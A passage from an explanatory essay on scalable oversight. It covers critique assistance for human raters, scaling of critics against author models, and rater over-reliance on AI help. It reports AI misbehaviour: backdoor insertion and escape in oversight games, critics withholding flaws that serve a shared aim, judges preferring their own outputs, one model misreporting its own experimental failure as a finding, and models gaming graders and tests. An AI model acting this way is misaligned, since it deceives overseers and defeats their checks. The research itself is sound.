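Finally, the critic may share the author model's weaknesses. If a model can recognise 70 of the 100 errors in its draft, it may correct those before showing it. A copy of the same model acting as critic would tend to recognise the same 70 errors and miss most of the other 30. A different critic that independently recognised 70 per cent of errors would name 21 of those 30. Two copies might also share an aim, and the critic could then leave out flaws that serve it. The shared model in the 2022 summary study had learned only by imitation, so it could not have deliberately withheld criticism in this way.

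### Whether a task gap is an adequate stand-in

A rater who was short of time can confirm most true critiques once he looks at them, but one who lacks the concepts often cannot. Researchers who rely on task gaps have to assume that the reason a rater fails doesn't matter. On that assumption, a verdict no better than chance is equally useless in both cases, and a method that fixes one is promising for the other. Defenders can reply that experiments may use gaps in knowledge instead of time, and that a good critic can teach the rater what he needs to know. This is fair, but it supports experiments like those with surgery and Lojban much more than the summary experiment.

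The argument also depends on the assumption that methods which close many task gaps will close new ones. Cotra makes this assumption openly. If the same tools worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason why they would stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. But some expert can close every gap in such a series, so the series never includes a problem that is too hard for everyone. The debate results also changed with how researchers created the gap, even on one set of stories. Cotra's condition is still useful for deciding what evidence to collect. A benefit that stayed the same from novices to near-experts in five unrelated fields would be much better evidence than a large benefit for one group. None of the experiments described here tested one method across graded levels of ability.

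Another assumption is that the assistant in the experiment goes wrong in the same ways as a superhuman one would. Some direct evidence contradicts this. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the correct answer. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

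Researchers can make the test harder by instructing a model to defend a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues see this as a strength of debate, because even a well-behaved model then presents the best case it can for something false. But the instruction doesn't make the model any better at misleading. Carro and colleagues had to require their debaters to stick to an assigned line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. Spotting false arguments from such models is easier than spotting them from a model that is inclined to deceive and good at it.

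The last assumption is that the benefit changes gradually as the gap widens. This is plausible for Cotra's step from slightly worse to slightly better than the best people, but much less so for a step to something like AlphaGo Zero. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites simulated oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A developer could take small steps and measure the decline at each one, but would need correct answers to measure against, and human experts can supply those only until the models surpass them.

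Task gaps seem a reasonable stand-in for cases where raters lack time or ordinary knowledge, which will include much of the work of very capable systems. They are a poor stand-in for the additional problems in the previous section, because few of those problems arise when researchers hide a text or limit raters' time.

### Chess and Go as a test with known answers

Researchers can use board games to deal with the shortage of correct answers. Chess and Go programs are far better than any person, and the result of a game doesn't depend on human judgement. Researchers could show a player a position and two moves, one a serious mistake, and have programs argue for each. They could then score the player's choice against the analysis of the strongest program available.

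Chess also has a scale for measuring the system gap. In the Elo rating system, a player rated Δ points below his opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. This is 0.24 for a gap of 200 points, 0.09 for 400 and 0.01 for 800. By using weaker and stronger programs as advisers, researchers could widen the system gap in known steps while the players and positions stay the same. They could vary the task gap separately by giving players one minute or an hour.

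*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes something similar. Its oracles are chess programs that only give advice. Developers would first train them with other programs as the players, which allows millions of games, and people could play afterwards. According to the paper, an oracle advising a person would benefit from understanding human psychology as well as chess, even if its goal were to help that person win.

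*Deception Chess*, a post from November 2023, reports a small trial in which people acted as the advisers. A weak player called Alex played against a chess program while three stronger players advised him. One adviser was honest and two were lying. Alex knew that some of them wanted him to lose. The organiser roughly estimated that the players' ratings ranged from 800–900 to 1500–1600. A gap of 700 points would give the weaker player an expected score of about 0.02 against the stronger one.

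Alex won. He said judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of good moves himself, which is the assumption behind critique assistance. But he didn't work out whom to trust, and ended the game 70 per cent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had given mostly good advice to win his trust, planning to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the liar never got the chance.

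At move 21, the honest adviser recommended an active queen move, and the same liar objected that the queen might get trapped, a danger he had made up. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. A chess program later showed that the danger was real and the quieter move was best. The honest adviser had given the worst advice at that point, and an invented objection had led Alex to the right move. This was one game against a weak opponent, and both Alex and the organiser doubted that the result would hold for a much larger gap in skill.

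Replacing these advisers with chess programs would create a real system gap, but only in chess. Programs normally give a score and a sequence of moves as their explanation. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that these sequences are often too hard for most players to follow, especially non-experts. Experimenters would have to add a language model to explain the moves in words, and its explanation might not match the program's calculation. Players can also test a claim by moving the pieces, which isn't possible with most research reports or business plans.

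By definition, a system gap includes one system being better at choosing what the rater will believe, a skill that chess programs lack. The liar who won Alex's trust thought that deceiving people in conversation might be one of the last skills at which AI becomes superhuman. If he is right, chess experiments can test whether people can use advice they do not fully understand, long before any experiment can test them against a superhuman persuader.

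## Stronger author models and stronger critics

Developers tend to improve author models and critics together, often by building both on the same new model. A more capable author model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes are usually harder to find. A more capable critic finds more of them. For small improvements, the change in D₁, the detection rate with critiques, is roughly

ΔD₁ ≈ k × Δc − h × Δa

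where Δa and Δc are the improvements in the author model and the critic, h is the detection lost for each unit of improvement in the author model, and k is the detection gained for each unit of improvement in the critic. If both improve by the same amount, assisted raters catch a larger share of flaws only if k is greater than h.

OpenAI's experiments with assisted raters don't provide either number. In 2022, for example, every assisted rater saw critiques from the researchers' best model. The evidence on scaling comes from judgements of the critiques themselves and from contests between models that involve no human rater.

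### Self-critiques from five models

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of differing ability to write and criticise summaries. The models' sizes were not directly comparable, partly because the models were trained on different texts, so the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted the contractors' writing.

Contractors found nothing to criticise in less than 15 per cent of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30 per cent of the strongest models'. The stronger models presumably wrote better summaries, but some of their flaws may also have been harder to see. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked only at summaries in which a contractor had found a flaw, and paired authors and critics of different ability. Even among these summaries, those by stronger models were harder to criticise, and stronger critics did better. When each model criticised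 its own summaries, contractors found the stronger models' critiques helpful more often, so on this measure k was greater than h.

The trend also held across all the summaries, including those in which contractors had found no flaw. But the contractors decided what counted as helpful, and they sometimes accepted complaints that were true but trivial. On four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, a program checked whether each critique was correct, and the trend was less consistent. Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They also did not know whether the trend would hold if both the author model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. That doubt matters more now because developers routinely use reinforcement learning on the models they release, whereas the models in the study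 were trained only to imitate contractors.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques contained useful information by having models revise their summaries with and without a critique. Revisions based on a critique seemed better than unguided revisions, but only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. Small models gained almost nothing from either kind of revision. Writing several unguided revisions and keeping the best one worked about as well as using critiques, or better. The large models' critiques therefore had some value, but perhaps no more than further attempts at the summary.

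### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic can help a rater only with flaws it can put into words. To find out how much models know about flaws but don't state, Saunders and colleagues compared three measures of the average quality of a model's final answers.

| Measure | How the model arrives at an answer |
|---|---|
| Generator | It writes one answer |
| Discriminator | It writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw |
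| Critique | It writes two answers and a critique of each, and a person keeps the answer with the less serious valid criticism |

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and we pair them at random. Both answers are good in a quarter of pairs, both are bad in another quarter, and one is good in the remaining half. If the model recognises the good answer in 80 per cent of the mixed pairs, it ends up with a good answer 65 per cent of the time. If a person relying on its critiques picks correctly in 65 per cent of the mixed pairs, they end up with a good answer 57.5 per cent of the time. Compared with the original 50 per cent, the model's ability to recognise flaws adds 15 points and its ability to state them adds 7.5, which leaves a gap of 7.5 points between recognising and articulating.

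On summaries, this gap was positive and stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. The models apparently recognised flaws they didn't describe, and the larger ones were no closer to describing all of them. Part of the gap may come from models guessing which contractor wrote an answer. The summary scores also depended on contractors who sometimes missed flaws.

Among the artificial tasks, the gap was positive for the 3-SAT puzzles but negative for addition and for a set of reading-comprehension questions, where critiques picked out good answers better than the model's own yes-or-no judgement. Critiques can do better because the model can raise a doubtful objection and a checker can reject it, whereas the yes-or-no judgement gets no such check. Critiques of summaries had the same advantage, so the measured gap there may be too small. The gap for most of the artificial tasks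 may have shrunk as models got larger, but the trend was the opposite for the reading questions.

Critics could still improve if the gap between the flaws they recognise and the flaws they state stayed constant. If one model recognises 80 of 100 flaws and states 60, and a stronger one recognises 90 and states 70, the stronger critic is more useful. But 20 of the 30 flaws it leaves out are ones it recognises, compared with 20 of 40 for the weaker model.

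### The thirtyfold estimate

Developers can also improve a critic without making the author model any stronger. McAleese and colleagues compared critics built on GPT-4-type models of several sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and so did models trained specifically as critics. The researchers extended the trend for ordinary ChatGPT and estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT used without its search method. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less compute than ChatGPT's, so training a model to criticise seems to raise k × Δc with relatively little compute.

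McAleese and colleagues themselves called the estimate a naive extrapolation. Curves that fit the tested model sizes almost equally well can diverge quickly beyond the largest. Suppose critics built with 1, 10 and 100 per cent of GPT-4's compute miss 60, 50 and 43 per cent of bugs. A straight line that falls by 8.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute passes within a point of all three results and reaches 30 per cent at about 30 times GPT-4's compute. A curve on which each tenfold increase brings seven-tenths of the previous improvement fits all three exactly, but does not reach 30 per cent until nearly 30,000 times GPT-4's compute.

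The estimate also holds the bugs fixed, but a model with 30 times the compute would write different code and make different mistakes. The comparison therefore gives an estimate for the critic but not for h. Even with the same author model, the critic's advantage depends on the kind of bug. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs. On natural flaws, CriticGPT without the search method could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to CriticGPT's more cautious critiques and lesser training. When they gave ChatGPT a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more of the natural flaws and made fewer false claims.

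In a later experiment on a different supervision method, the gains did not carry over to a larger model. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026), Anthropic had nine copies of Claude look for ways in which a weak model could teach a stronger one to judge chat responses. Their best method closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak teacher and the stronger model's full ability, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. Those experiments used open models with at most 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable production model, the improvement was half a point and not statistically significant. Anthropic suspects that the way the production model expresses preferences may be partly responsible, and it tried only one simple way of measuring them.

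### Contests between models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the abilities to supervise and to evade supervision change as models improve. In each of the paper's games, one model, the Guard, tries to supervise, and another, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Each model has a separate Elo rating for each role. The Guard's chance of winning follows the chess formula from the previous section, 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400)), where Δ is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's.

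The researchers then related these ratings to a model's general ability g, for which they used its Elo rating from public votes on chatbot responses. A model too weak to understand a game gains nothing from a small improvement, and one that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain. Between those points they assumed that skill rises in a straight line:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
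- E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂

Here α is the number of rating points gained in the game for each point of general ability. Guards and Houdinis have different values of α, which serve much the same purpose as k and h. If α is 0.5 for the Guard and 1 for the Houdini, a 400-point improvement in both players' general ability raises the Houdini's rating by 200 points more than the Guard's. A Guard that started with an even chance of winning would then win 24 per cent of the time.

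The four games gave very different slopes. In the last column, the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's, so voters would prefer its responses to the Guard's about 91 per cent of the time.

| Game | The Guard's job | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent through discussion | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
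| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard improves, the debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | The Houdini improves faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated company | The Guard improves, the Houdini barely changes | 9.4% |

Debate has the most favourable slopes, but its estimated success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimated success rates fall further as the gap widens.

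These estimates already allow for building up supervision in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game, from the product of the success rates at each stage:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Smaller steps make each stage safer, but they require more stages, any of which can fail. If each of ten stages succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes the stages are independent, and the researchers note that real failures might compound or cancel out.

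Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a critique experiment. The Houdini inserts a flaw that makes a program give a wrong output on some input while still passing its tests. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder for the Guard to detect. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a more capable model doesn't automatically hide its flaws better. However, the models were only prompted to insert backdoors, not trained to evade the Guard, and Engels and colleagues say people would often find the backdoors obvious.

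Every overseer in the study was a language model, including the debate judge. The favourable trend in debate came from replacing the judge with a more capable one, which a developer cannot keep doing with human raters. If the judge stays the same while the debaters improve, the fitted lines predict almost no change in accuracy. A rater with a critic might behave more like a Guard that keeps improving, but only if the critic's ability carries over into the rater's verdicts, which these games don't test.

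### Errors that the critic shares

A critic's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness if the critic makes the same mistakes as the author model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the overlap expected by chance. The paper found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

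In a hypothetical case with 100 questions, the author model and the critic are equally accurate, and the critic catches the author model's error whenever it can answer the question correctly itself.

| Pair of models | Author model's errors | Errors the critic shares | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% accurate, independent errors | 20 | 4 | 16 (80%) |
| Each 95% accurate, independent errors | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 (95%) |
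| Each 95% accurate, overlapping errors | 5 | 3 | 2 (40%) |

If errors stayed independent, the stronger critic would catch almost everything. With the overlap in the last row, its detection rate is half that of the weaker critic, and it misses almost as many errors (three instead of four). A developer who tested the critic on another company's author model could easily miss the problem, because the shared errors might not appear there.

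Strong models naturally make some mistakes that a copy acting as critic might well make too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes giving models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, includes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that read only the finished report might miss the mistake. To catch it, the critic would have to suspect the set-up, which GPT-6 Astra had failed to do with full access to the experiment. Hong and colleagues did not test whether a second copy would have done better.

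### Critics that prefer their own model's work

A critic can also notice a flaw but treat it too leniently because it is biased toward the author's writing style. This is hard to measure because a good model that rates its own answers highly may be right. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each attempted 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, including its own. It found 21 that met its standards of scientific integrity, of which 11 were its own and six came from an earlier OpenAI model. Scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases. The counts could mean that GPT-6 Astra was the most careful researcher or that it judged its own papers generously.

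Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from differences in quality. Two strong models gave scores out of 10 to answers from 20 models, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. They then counted how often a judge chose its own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include its own answers. More capable models often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes more. Asking judges to compare accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. The method relies on the two scoring models to identify answers of equal quality, but human experts agreed with them on about 80 per cent of deliberately difficult pairs.

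Work in other fields also points to self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about as much, so using a different model from the same family doesn't avoid the problem. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was about 8 per cent smaller when the names were revealed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks with images, though it was fairly weak in GPT-4o. It also found a family preference among models built on Alibaba's Qwen, in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a different model.

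Models seem able to find fault with their own work when the fault is clear. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts to precise instructions. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it, and the model then accepted or rejected the edit. The models showed little or no resistance to valid corrections of their own drafts, but the test was narrow, covering only four models and one kind of task.

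Judging how serious a flaw is leaves more room for bias. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes agents that spent six days on questions from unpublished research papers and repeatedly reviewed their own drafts. These reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. Yet on one paper the agent's reviews mostly recommended a "weak reject", while the experts rejected it outright. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI review tools. There were only two papers, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. In this case, a rater would have received useful critiques along with too favourable a verdict.

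### Planted flaws and flaws that training selects

The planted flaws in the 2024 code study were harder to spot and more severe than the natural flaws. If the author model makes mostly careless mistakes, an experiment with planted flaws like these could understate how much of the model's real output raters can supervise.

A person who plants a flaw makes a few attempts and relies on their own idea of what is hard to see. But when a developer trains the author model on human approval, the model produces a great many outputs, and training makes the ones that raters approve more common, whatever the reason for the approval. Flaws lower an output's reward only if raters catch them, so the flaws that remain are increasingly ones that raters miss, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this.

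The idealised account of training from the first section, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr) and rescales, shows how strong this effect can be. Let the reward r be the chance that a rater approves the output, and let β, the strength of training, be 2. Suppose raters approve every correct output, and catch 90 per cent of obvious flaws and 20 per cent of obscure ones. Obvious and obscure flaws are equally common at first.

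| | Easier task, before | Easier task, after | Harder task, before | Harder task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50% | 71% | 10% | 21% |
| Outputs with an obvious flaw | 25% | 6% | 45% | 16% |
| Outputs with an obscure flaw | 25% | 24% | 45% | 63% |
| Detection rate among flawed outputs | 55% | 34% | 55% | 34% |
| Flawed outputs that raters approve, as a share of all outputs | 22.5% | 19.5% | 40.5% | 52.3% |

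Training makes more of the model's outputs correct on both tasks. The detection rate falls by the same amount on both because it depends only on the mix of flaws. On the easier task, raters approve slightly fewer flawed outputs because correct ones replace many of them. On the harder task, the model seldom produces a correct output, so obscure flaws replace obvious ones and raters approve more flawed work.

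More generally, let d be the chance that raters catch a given flaw and D the average of d over the flawed outputs. Then

dD/dβ = −Var(d)

where Var(d) is the variance of d across those outputs. The detection rate falls fastest when some flaws are much easier to catch than others, and doesn't fall at all if every flaw is equally easy to catch. In practice, models also learn kinds of flaws that were absent at the start, which this calculation leaves out.

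The 2022 author model learned only by imitation, so its flaws had not been filtered by training against raters. ChatGPT's flaws had been, but the 2024 study used only planted bugs and natural flaws that raters had already caught. The experiments therefore measured assistance mostly on flaws that such training would tend to remove or that people had thought of.

Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's errors harder for raters to catch, and that a method that detected deliberately trained misbehaviour almost perfectly did no better than chance on these errors. Since then, Shapira and colleagues (2026) have explained mathematically how training amplifies raters' mistakes in their analysis of sycophancy, and METR has found agents passing automatic tests without doing the task as intended. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*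 (2026), had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Together, these sources support the mechanism, but they don't measure how much harder it has become for human raters to catch current models' flaws.

Using critiques during training would change which flaws survive. If a critic helped raters catch 70 per cent of obscure flaws instead of 20, training on their judgements would remove far more of those flaws. But training would then favour flaws that both the critic and the raters miss, including errors the critic shares with the author model. An assistance effect measured before this training could therefore overstate how well the same critic and raters would do afterwards.

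## What raters do when the assistant is wrong

A critic that misses a flaw can leave the rater worse off than no critic. The rater might have found the flaw alone, but after reading a list of other problems he may stop looking. If the critic invents a flaw, the rater may reject an output that he would rightly have approved. The average effect of assistance includes these losses but can easily hide them, because most assistants in experiments are right more often than wrong.

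### Splitting the average

Suppose the assistant is right on a share m of the items. Let q₁ be the raters' accuracy on those items and q₀ their accuracy on the items the assistant gets wrong. Assistance then changes overall accuracy by

m × Δq₁ + (1 − m) × Δq₀

If the assistant is right in 80 per cent of cases, a 10-point gain in rater accuracy on those cases and a 30-point loss on the rest average out to a 2-point gain. A study that reported only the average would show a small improvement, even though raters corrected far fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

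Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong and the rater would have done better alone. The same person can't judge an item for the first time both with and without help, so researchers estimate over-reliance as the fall in q₀ from the unassisted group to the assisted group. Under-reliance means failing to benefit from the assistant when it is right, and it appears as mistakes that assisted raters still make on those items.

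In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. ChatGPT's explanations, which gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time, raised the workers' accuracy from 59 to 74 per cent. Passages retrieved from Wikipedia did about as well (73 per cent) but took two and a half times as long to use. The two kinds of help differed much more than these averages suggest.

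| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 26 points when they were right and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong. At those rates, they would raise average accuracy as long as more than 35 per cent of them were right, so an assistant that was right only half the time would still appear to help.

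When people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it.

Recchia and colleagues measured how far talking to a model moved people towards its answer. On average, conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. In the group's second study, people researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong.

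Showing people arguments for both answers reduces over-reliance, but it also makes them less accurate when the single explanation would have been right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent where the single explanation was wrong, and lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent where the explanation was right. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who saw paired arguments also moved less towards the model's answer overall.

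### Ten ways of helping fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared more forms of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth.

The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence. The assistant was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for people working alone.

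On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore proposed accepting the assistant's verdicts when it was confident and sending the other sentences to people. They also tested which form of help those people should get.

The experiment had ten conditions, with an average of 72 participants in each and nobody in more than one. One group worked unassisted. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The participants rated 611 sentences, but the main analysis covers the 280 with the lowest confidence. The interface warned assisted participants in several places that the output could be misleading.

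| What people saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence helped people most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Evidence without a verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The opposing outputs produced the lowest average, 64.9 per cent, though they did not cause over-reliance. They also gave people twice as much text as any other condition, and some people may have ignored it.

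Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem. The researchers offered separate groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy. With the bonus, unassisted people did somewhat better on the sentences the assistant had got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted people.

### One significant gain among nine comparisons

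Only search results with evidence produced a statistically significant gain over working alone (p = .023). The paper mentions no correction for making nine such comparisons. If no form of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach .023 is 1 − 0.977⁹, or about 19 per cent. The comparisons all share one unassisted group, so the true figure is probably a little lower. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives .21, well short of significance.

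The size of the gain is also slightly unclear, because a figure caption gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3 per cent and the statistical appendix gives it as 67.3. The lower number is probably correct, since it agrees with the accuracies in the two halves of the split, and it would make the gain 6 points instead of 4. Among the people offered a bonus, evidence was associated with a non-significant gain of 3.5 points. Evidence may well have helped, but these results are weak support for a general rule about how to design assistance.

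The evidence for over-reliance is stronger. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell in both conditions that combined evidence, reasoning and verdicts (p < .001 in each), and both results remained significant after correction for nine comparisons. Accuracy fell less among people who saw only a verdict and its confidence, and that result (p = .042) was not significant after correction.

Jain and colleagues then combined the assistant's confident verdicts with majority votes of people who had seen the evidence. This raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the votes came from unassisted people and 87.7 per cent for the assistant alone. The evidence may not explain the whole difference between the two groups of people, because the assisted votes came from a later round open to people who had already practised the task.

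The scheme also gives people no chance to correct many of the errors. The assistant's accuracy figures imply about 236 mistakes, of which about 125 were in sentences that people never saw because the assistant's confidence was above the threshold. These confident mistakes made up roughly three-quarters of the errors that remained at the end. A developer worried about rare but confident mistakes would need another way to find them.

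### Practice removes the gain

The researchers later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and other fact-checking work. Unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it rose from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent, about as much as evidence had added in the first round.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the assistant's full output, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent (p = .004). The assistant had not changed, but raters could now lose more accuracy by deferring to it.

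Learning may not explain all of the improvement. Less able raters may have left the pool, which would raise the average even if nobody got better. People could also take part in more than one condition this time, so some unassisted raters may have learned search methods from the assistant. Whatever the cause, the results of a study that stopped after its first round would have favored a form of help that soon stopped working for the same pool.

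### Fewer corrections across eight datasets

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found over-reliance across a wider range of tasks. Rishub Jain, a lead author of the Google DeepMind study, also led this one. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, judgements of whether an AI's message was deceptive, and decisions about whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

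One form of help showed raters up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short rationale. Raters did not see which answer the model preferred. The other used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split the task into smaller questions. The model filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit, and left the rest to them.

| Help, and the model used to split the items | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
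|---|---|---|---|
| None, split by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None, split by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by 2 points or less, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Of the items Sonnet got wrong, unassisted raters got about 500 right, while raters who were given its candidate answers got only about 280 right.

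Hiding the model's preference did not prevent this. On the deception dataset, when the model's favourite answer was wrong but another listed candidate was correct, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11 per cent of the time. In one conversation from that dataset, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend". The AI chose one that assumed the user was male, then told the user it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which matched the label. Of the three raters shown candidate answers, two said it was not deceptive, even though they could read in one candidate that the earlier reply had implied the user was male.

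Dividing the task into smaller questions was meant to keep people involved, but it often left them little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96 per cent of the answers overall, and all of them in 86.5 per cent of sessions.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are "not identified causal effects". They collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. On the robot plans, for example, raters correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with smaller questions. But 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on this dataset, about 175 each, while 43 people made the judgements with smaller questions, about 45 each. The unassisted group may have done better because it included a few good raters, or because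 its members had more practice.

The split is also imprecise. It uses answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Some labels are doubtful too. In one apparent case of over-reliance, raters had followed the model in calling an AI's behaviour suspicious, and the researchers found that the transcript did contain the data theft the model had described.

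Two processing errors distorted the results, and the researchers fixed and disclosed both. On one dataset, old ratings brought the unassisted groups to about seven people per item, while the assisted groups had three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from raters who were helped by smaller questions, which made that form of help look better.

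These problems make the exact losses uncertain. They don't easily explain why accuracy fell on the models' errors while rising on the items the models got right, since a weaker group of raters would probably do worse on both. The same pattern appeared in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, which used a separate group of raters for each condition.

### How critiques differ from verdicts and evidence

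These forms of help all differ somewhat from a critique. A verdict can endorse or reject an output, but a critic only gives reasons to reject it, so trusting a critic has different results from trusting a verdict.

| Help | What the rater sees | Risk if the rater trusts it completely |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A judgement, often with reasons | He repeats every mistake in the verdicts |
| Candidate answers | Several answers with reasons | He chooses the most persuasive one |
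| Evidence | Quotations from sources | He misses whatever the selection leaves out |
| Critiques | Alleged flaws in the output | He rejects good outputs over invented flaws and overlooks flaws that no critique mentions |

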